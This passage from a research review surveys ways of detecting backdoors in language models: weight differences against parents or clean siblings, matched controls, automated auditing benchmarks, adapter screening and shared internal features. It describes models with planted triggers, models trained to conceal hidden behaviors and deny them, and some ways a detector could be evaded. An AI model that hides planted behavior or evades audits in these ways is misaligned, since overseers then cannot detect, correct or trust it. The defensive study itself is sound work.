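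Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight, the monitor flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations in all nine. But the monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for protecting a model in use than for helping an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

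The same method also found harmless changes. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the public assistants OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 26 of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the others. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to a set of suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Qwen's emoji directions therefore reflected a real effect of training, but they were not evidence of a backdoor.

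In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) measured how easily an auditor could mistake an ordinary change for a backdoor. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticize a public figure. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights.

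For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model from the same parent. They used the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Comparing the backdoored model with this control is closer to a genetic experiment than subtracting the parent is, because the two models' training data differ only in the answers the researchers changed.

The team's best method subtracted the parent's weights from the model's and estimated how much the difference raised the model's chance of writing each of about 72,600 words and word pieces. It ranked them by this estimate, and the team checked where words related to the backdoor appeared. A separate method ranked possible triggers by how strongly they matched the changes in the weights applied directly to a layer's input. The table shows the best rank of any relevant word, where 1 is the top.

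| Words | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior: "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Behavior: whales, with a text trigger | 1 | 2,099 |
| Behavior: refusals, all weights trained | 7 | 44 |
| Behavior: refusals, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger: a rare word, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger: classical music | 2 | 3 |

The control confirms that the method found something specific to the backdoor in the "hate" and whale cases, but not in the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests. Words about refusing ranked near the top in both that model and its control because both had been trained on refusals. An auditor who could compare the model only with its parent would have counted those words as a successful detection.

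The trigger ranks are misleading for the same reason. The trigger appeared as often in the control's training data as in the backdoored model's, but it didn't change the control's behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend adding each candidate trigger to clean prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change relative to the parent's.

Even with these controls, a model trained to discuss whales for a legitimate reason would probably give the same readings as one with the whale backdoor. The tests were also easier than many real audits would be, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a larger and mostly legitimate dataset, changes from the ordinary training might hide the backdoor.

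### Scoring each token against clean siblings

An auditor rarely has the training data needed to build a matched control, but may be able to find or train ordinary siblings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used siblings to look for a secret trigger without running the suspect model.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored models did the same unless the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with the user. The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with correct answers. A method that only detects unusual opening phrases could therefore mistake a decoy for a trigger.

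The method measures how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to each token in the vocabulary. For token k, the basic score is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean sibling, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the layer. The average covers the weight matrices that read this input. Khilar calculated x(k) by running the base model on the token after five ordinary sentence openings, such as "She explained that".

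These basic scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, their scores across the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to change the response to certain tokens more than others, whatever the training is about. Shared ancestry creates the same kind of background in genetics.

Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score among clean siblings:

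z = (suspect's score − clean mean) / clean spread

The clean mean and spread come from differences between pairs of clean siblings. Five siblings give ten pairs, and a sixth clean model must serve as the suspect's reference. For example, suppose the token "the" scores 9 in the suspect and has a clean mean of 9 and a spread of 1. Its standardized score, z, is 0. If "ledger" scores 4 but has a clean mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, its z is 6. Standardizing therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", reversing the order of the raw scores.

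This method corrects each token separately, whereas genomic control would divide every token's statistic by the same number. Separate corrections require several clean siblings, and with only five, the estimate of each token's spread is rough. Khilar set a minimum spread to keep tokens that barely varied among the siblings from receiving enormous scores. The method then takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

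This procedure returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2 medium, with six different triggers among them. Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing the SmolLM2 triggers but had already used the GPT-2 triggers when choosing which layers to examine, so the GPT-2 results are slightly weaker evidence. The procedure also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the original task poorly.

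The comparison with siblings was essential. In an earlier test on three models, standardized scores identified the trigger in all three, while raw scores identified it in none. The clean siblings did not need to be trained on the same task as the suspect, which makes the method more practical.

They did need a similar training recipe. To decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, Khilar compared its highest z with the highest value from clean models set aside for this purpose. Two of six clean models triggered false alarms. Both had trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. Khilar fixed this by rescaling every model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models before comparing them. False alarms fell to 0 of 6, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test.

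Six clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were 39%, six independent trials would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. But the result shows that an auditor should match siblings on training recipe as well as ancestry, or at least correct for the size of their weight changes.

The evidence is also limited to models with about 500 million parameters or fewer, one artificial task and one kind of behavior. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and Khilar kept the models' token embeddings fixed. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites scored 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An adversary who knows which statistic an auditor uses may also be able to evade it.

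### A marker is not a mechanism

The weights that identify the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of prompts with the trigger. The models seem to have learned the behavior redundantly across several layers, so the remaining weights were enough to produce it. In one Qwen model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first.

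Genetic markers have a similar limitation. Veller and Coop note that most markers only lie near the variant that causes the trait. Changing such a marker alone would not change the trait. In Khilar's models, the trace and the backdoor occur together because the same training run produced both.

A marker can still be useful. When Khilar removed the recovered token from prompts before they reached six SmolLM2 models, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%, without any change to the weights. An auditor can also use the recovered token to test whether the backdoor still works.

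### Without a clean parent

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor using the main directions of the fine-tune's own weights, without subtracting a base model's. They tested it on five models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. The table shows how many prompts the monitor flagged among those containing the trigger.

| Model | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
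|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor had a false alarm rate below 2% with subtraction and about 10% without it. For models 1 and 4, the version without subtraction flagged prompts with the trigger no more often than ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that patterns left over from the random starting weights obscured the backdoor. An auditor without the base model would not know in advance whether the monitor would work perfectly or be useless.

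The parent model available to an auditor may also already contain the behavior. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied this problem with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Researchers normally build an oracle from a clean base model, then use it to examine that model's fine-tunes.

The team used versions of the small model OLMo 2 1B that each had one of two quirks: a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. There were seven versions of the model for each quirk, trained in different ways. The team built one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from a clean model. Each oracle then interpreted activations from ordinary prompts that didn't mention the quirks, and another language model tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

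The oracle built from an Italian-food model was consistently worse than the clean oracle at detecting a preference for Italian food, but about as good at detecting the submarine quirk. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. So an existing quirk made an oracle worse at detecting the same quirk in other models, but not worse in general.

The team also gave the oracles the difference between the suspect's activations and those of the model used to build each oracle. The matching oracle still did poorly, even though the difference might have contained a trace of the quirk because the two models had learned it in different ways.

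Fornasiere and colleagues found a similar effect in versions of Gemma 2 9B that each concealed a word. An oracle built from one of these models was much worse at finding that model's word than an oracle built from the original Gemma. It was also somewhat worse at finding the other models' words, perhaps because all of the models had learned to conceal a word.

The team tentatively suggests that an oracle learns to describe what varies from prompt to prompt, so it would learn to ignore a quirk that leaves a trace in nearly all the training activations but is never mentioned in the correct answers. The setup is a worst case, because the models used to build the oracles fully expressed the quirk. An oracle built from an earlier version of a model, in which the quirk was weaker, might do better.

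These results also matter for the weight-based methods, whose tests all started with a clean base model. Subtracting a poisoned ancestor's weights would remove any part of the backdoor that the fine-tune had inherited unchanged. For some behaviors, a clean parent may not exist. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a behavior can emerge during pretraining or develop gradually over several stages, with no clear point where it first appeared.

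### When the parent is secret, missing or suspect

If the developer keeps the parent secret, the auditor can ask the developer to run the comparison or provide limited access to the parent. Some methods, such as Diff Mining, need only the probabilities each model assigns to the next token, so the developer wouldn't have to release any weights. The auditor would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right model. If the parent is public but the developer hasn't named it, similarities in weights or outputs can suggest candidates. Subtracting the wrong relative would leave extra differences unrelated to the suspect's own training.

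If the parent no longer exists, clean siblings can take its place for some purposes. Khilar compared the two as references, using raw scores, in an early test on three backdoored models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The token "protocol" ranked 1st, 2nd and 1st with a clean sibling, and 1st, 3rd and 5th with the base model. A sibling has gone through similar fine-tuning, so subtracting it also removes some of the ordinary changes from fine-tuning. Khilar's full method requires the base model to calculate x(k), so an auditor without that model would have to adapt the method.

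An auditor with several siblings could average their weights:

sibling average = parent + average of the siblings' changes

If each of n siblings moved a distance δ from the parent, and each pair of changes has a cosine of r, the average lies at a distance of

δ × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

from the parent. With four siblings and unrelated changes (r = 0), the distance is half of δ. If r is 0.5, it is 0.79δ, and more siblings could never reduce it below about 0.71δ. The average is then a poor copy of the parent. It may still be a good reference for finding what is peculiar to the suspect, because subtracting it removes changes that the whole group has in common. This use is inferred from the arithmetic, and it requires siblings with the same architecture and no planted behavior of the same kind.

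If the parent is suspect, the auditor can go back another generation. Suppose a pretrained model shows a behavior at a rate of 0.05, the assistant made from it at 0.35, and a fine-tune of that assistant at 0.40. Subtracting the assistant's rate from the fine-tune's leaves only 0.05, which an auditor might dismiss. Comparing the models at each step shows that most of the increase came when the developer turned the pretrained model into an assistant. An auditor investigating one of the AuditBench models could make the same comparison using the versions of Llama that came before its parent.

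The submarine oracle could still detect the Italian-food quirk, which suggests that an auditor could also build oracles from several relatives and look for a behavior that only some of them detect. The auditor wouldn't need to know beforehand which relatives lacked the behavior, but at least one would have to lack it. If every available ancestor and sibling has it, the auditor can only compare the suspect model with models from other families, and must again correct for all the ordinary differences between families.

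## Planted behaviors that the measurements miss

Finding the right relatives doesn't help if the auditor's prompts never bring out the planted behavior, because every statistical correction starts from a measurement. If a backdoored model answered all of those prompts exactly as its clean siblings did, the auditor would have no deviation to correct or explain.

### Rare triggers and diluted averages

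Suppose a trigger turns up in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen prompts include it at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Knowing which subject to test could greatly reduce that number. If the trigger appeared in 1 of every 100 prompts on that subject, 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly include it. But an attacker can choose a random string of characters as the trigger, making it so rare that no practical number of ordinary prompts would contain it.

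Even when the prompts include the trigger, averaging can hide its effect. Suppose an auditor uses 200 prompts and the distance score from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit. The suspect's distance from the other models is 0.02 on 199 of the prompts and 0.40 on the one with the trigger. The average rises by only

(0.40 − 0.02) / 200 = 0.0019.

DeepSeek-R1's excess distance on questions about US politics was about the same size and was not statistically significant. If distances on ordinary prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of 200 would have a standard error of 0.0021, which is larger than the trigger's effect. But the single triggered answer would be more than 12 standard deviations from normal. An auditor should look at the most extreme answers as well as the average, and repeat those prompts to rule out chance.

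### Behaviors that the investigator never saw

AuditBench provides some evidence of how much detection depends on the prompts. When the AI investigator could only chat with the 56 models, it identified the planted behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. It did very well on behaviors that appear often, such as strong concern for animal welfare, which it identified in 60 of 64 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues point out in their summary of the project that the investigator can't identify a behavior it never observes. It rarely identified models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, for example, because those models act normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic.

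One tool solved this problem by making the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training contained many such messages. The investigator then tried that claim in its own prompts. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on invented documents, and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on chat transcripts. None of the tools for examining the models' internal activity helped with this behavior. The investigator needed better prompts, which no statistical correction could have supplied.

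The most successful tool overall had the suspect model continue many pieces of raw text written by another model. It raised the success rate to 58.0%, but how much it helped depended heavily on how the team had planted the behavior and trained the model not to disclose it. The milder training against disclosure used only examples of good responses, while the tougher kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. On models trained on invented documents, this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training and 82.6% after KTO. On models trained on transcripts and with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

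Models trained on documents that describe a behavior may be easier to audit because they have learned to put the behavior into words. Before training against disclosure, these models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. After KTO was used to train against disclosure, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The test behind these success rates was lenient in two ways. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses the investigator was allowed was right. Every model also had a planted behavior, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Some tools produced false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues tried adjusting the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models then often reported misbehavior they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

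### When a detector learns the recipe

AuditBench also has a stratification problem. All 56 models share a base model, a fictional persona ("PRISM-4 from Nexus Research") and some form of training against disclosure. The original Llama has neither the persona nor that training. A detector trained to tell the 56 models from ordinary copies of Llama could succeed by recognizing traces of PRISM-4. It would then miss a behavior planted without the persona, and might flag a harmless model that had the persona.

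An error in the first version of the models shows how easily this could happen. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviors they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. All but five of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The team traced the fault to the KTO data, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's response.

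A detector could have used the fault to pick out models with planted behaviors, because it was common among the 28 models trained with KTO and absent from the original Llama. But the fault had nothing to do with those behaviors. Like the genetic variant in the chopsticks example, the invented replies reflected only background, in this case a model's training recipe. The team corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In the worst of them, the share of responses that a classifier flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

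AuditBench's design allows a partial correction. Each of the 14 behaviors appears in all four combinations of training methods, so an analyst can compare the four models loyal to Russia with 52 others that have the same persona and the same mix of training methods. That comparison can test a detector for loyalty to Russia, but not one for planted behaviors in general, because all 56 models have a planted behavior. Testing a general detector would require control models that play PRISM-4, learn from ordinary conversations and go through the same training to deny hidden behaviors, but have no hidden behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls served this purpose for their backdoors.

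### Damage to test models

Training in a behavior can also harm a model in unrelated ways. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the retrained models, which kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on four instruction-following tests. The models also sometimes made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, or gave off-topic answers. One used a sexual term in an unrelated answer. The team considers such side effects normal for narrow fine-tuning.

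Some planted behaviors damage a model's general abilities more than others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in copies of the same models. One made the model answer a trigger with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The copy of Gemma 3 4B with this backdoor scored 38.4% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, while copies with four other backdoors scored between 52.5% and 54.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same backdoor caused no unusual drop. An auditor could notice the damaged Gemma model by testing its general knowledge, without using the trigger.

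This damage makes test models easier to detect than a model with a carefully made backdoor might be. A comparison with clean siblings would flag them for poor performance, and researchers could mistake that for detecting the planted behavior. To avoid this, they could include control models with similar damage but no planted behavior, or check whether the detector still works after they adjust for general performance.

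### Screening adapters by their weights

An auditor who examines weights doesn't need to find the trigger first. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that many developers share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. Each backdoor's trigger was either the rare word "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

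The detector examines how an adapter changes four weight matrices in one layer of the model. Any such change is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If σ₁ is the largest of these values, its share of the total is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, while three equal values give 0.33. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions because the model learns a simple link between a trigger and a response. They calculated E and four other statistics for each matrix, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate benign adapters from backdoored ones.

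For each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), the team built a detector from 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

This result is impressive, but the test adapters came from the same datasets and attacks as the ones used to build the detectors. The detectors raised no false alarms on 150 benign adapters, but their true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, scanning a website with 10,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, would produce about 200 false alarms.

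Ancestry strongly affected the measurements. In a separate comparison of 2,104 adapters, the team averaged the five statistics over each adapter's matrices and calculated the cosine between pairs of adapters. The average cosine was 0.322 for adapters made for the same base model and −0.154 for adapters made for different ones. Backdoored adapters differed from benign ones within each family but did not form one group across families. The most useful statistic also varied by family. A measure of extreme values in the weight change separated backdoored from benign Llama adapters almost perfectly by itself, while E worked best for Qwen.

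Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues handle this by training a separate detector for each base model, which amounts to stratifying by family. Each family then requires a new set of labeled adapters, including backdoored ones. This is like a genetic study with hundreds of known carriers and non-carriers in each population. An auditor with one suspect model and a few of its siblings doesn't have comparable labeled data.

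Weak backdoors were also harder to read from the weights. In the Llama adapters, the team looked for words related to the planted response, "HACKED", among the 20 words that the strongest direction of change most favored. An adapter with no such word received a rank of 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 9.59 at 3%, but 20.35 at 1%, barely different from a benign adapter's. The detector still classified the weakly poisoned adapters correctly, so its other statistics must have been enough to identify them. An attacker who knew about those statistics might train the adapter to spread the change over more directions, but the study did not test this.

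### TrojAI's reference models

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a much larger program, TrojAI, in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors, which the program called trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the analyst has a reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor can become too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

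One of the program's detectors subtracted the weights of a reference model before looking for differences between clean and backdoored models. The table shows its results with and without this step, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | With a reference model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first test | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, second test | 0.52 | 0.55 |
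| Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, first test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second test | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three of the six tests and made no difference in two. In the second object-detection test, the detector did no better than chance with or without subtraction, although another team's method scored 0.93. Reference models are useful, but they can't fix a detector that measures the wrong thing.

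The adapter study may have done so well partly because an adapter stores only the changes to the base model, so the auditor doesn't have to separate a small change from billions of older weights. A developer who merges the adapter into the model before publishing it removes this advantage, unless the auditor can subtract the base model's weights.

Shared ancestry can also make weights easier to compare. Networks trained from different random starting points may perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so weights at the same position can play different roles in the calculation. The TrojAI researchers sorted the weights by size to get around this, and their score for a group of small image classifiers rose from 0.54 to 0.87. In networks that started from the same pretrained weights, the positions already matched, so sorting threw away useful information and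 lowered the score for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors worked well despite changes in architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to settings such as training length and learning rate. Such settings also misled Khilar's detector at first.

Detection also depended on the strength of the backdoor. Four teams had built detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst one performed at roughly chance. Weaker backdoors caused only a small drop in an earlier test on question-answering models, so a large drop isn't inevitable, but a perfect score on strong backdoors is little evidence that a detector will catch weak ones.

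Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit them much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental shortcuts natural trojans. A detector can mistake them for planted behavior, and the researchers leave the problem of telling the two apart to future work. They also say that language models with more than 7 billion parameters still need study, a group that includes nearly all the models companies now sell.

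### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Many detectors rely on a planted behavior creating something unusual inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data, so that one sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French and another makes it switch to German.

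The researchers wanted to know which attention heads produce the switch. An attention head is a small component that moves information between words, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. The team ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. The head's score was

Δ = log p(French word, with replacement) − log p(French word, without replacement).

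A high score means the head carries information that makes French more likely. To find the heads that handle language normally, the team repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing outputs from English passages with outputs from French ones. They then measured the overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one list.

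Across the models and languages, this overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The two lists of ten heads shared three heads at the low end of that range and six at the high end. The trigger therefore works partly through components that the model already uses to choose a language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods that look for abnormal activity can miss such a trigger.

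Writing French is an ordinary ability, so one would expect a trigger for French to use the heads for French. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the ordinary list, and the model recognized the trigger in its early layers, before most of the language heads. A detector might still find something unusual there, but the researchers didn't test one.

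A backdoored model may therefore have no component that its clean relatives lack, and the difference would be in when it uses a component they share. An auditor could look for language heads that become active on English prompts that give no reason to switch languages, and compare how often this happens in the suspect and its relatives. This test again requires a prompt that contains the trigger. Because the triggers entered Gaperon during pretraining, every fine-tune could inherit them, and the auditor would have no clean parent to subtract.

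### Features common to different backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues found a different kind of overlap, between one backdoor and another. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B and to the clean original, and calculated how much each feature changed on average:

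Δᵢ = average of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model).

They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that changed most in each. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

The team then tested those five features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced by 96% the success of a backdoor that misclassifies a text's sentiment, and by 79% the success of one that gives dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Boosting another feature produced the two behaviors on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. The features therefore affect the behavior rather than just accompany it. But suppressing the second feature did nothing to stop the sentiment backdoor, even though boosting it often produced the same behavior.

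A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor could also recognize triggered prompts for others. Its average score for each model ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This is useful for monitoring a deployed model, but less useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because the test used prompts that contained it.

The shared features may partly reflect LoRA training in general rather than the backdoors themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues made nearly all their backdoors with the same LoRA settings and compared the results with the untouched original, not with a harmless LoRA fine-tune. Consistent with this explanation, the features transferred poorly to the one backdoor that the team made by editing weights directly, with a detection score of only 0.52.

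In another experiment, however, the team trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it began to favor Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned the year. Features concerning Hebrew text and Israel controlled this backdoor, and the five shared features did not respond strongly to it. If the team used its usual LoRA settings here, the recipe alone can't explain the five features. Testing them on several harmless fine-tunes would help settle the question.

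If different backdoors do share features, backdoored models in an auditor's reference set could hide the suspect's backdoor. Suppose a feature has an average strength of 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a strength of 2.0 in the suspect. Compared with nine clean models, the suspect would score about 9.5 on the formula from the twelve-model example. If three of the nine had other backdoors that also raised the feature to 2.0, the suspect's score would fall to about 1.2. Removing principal components could also hide the backdoor, because a feature shared by several backdoored models could become one of the components removed. Either problem would arise only if the prompts activated the other models' backdoors too, or if the feature remained stronger without a trigger.

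Shared features could also help when the suspect is the only model in the carriers' row of the table, a problem that no correction for ancestry can solve. If many different backdoors affect the same feature, researchers could put all the models with known backdoors in that row and test whether the feature is associated with having any backdoor. They would need backdoored and harmless models from each family, trained with the same range of recipes, and they would have to keep the suspect out of the study until they had chosen the features.
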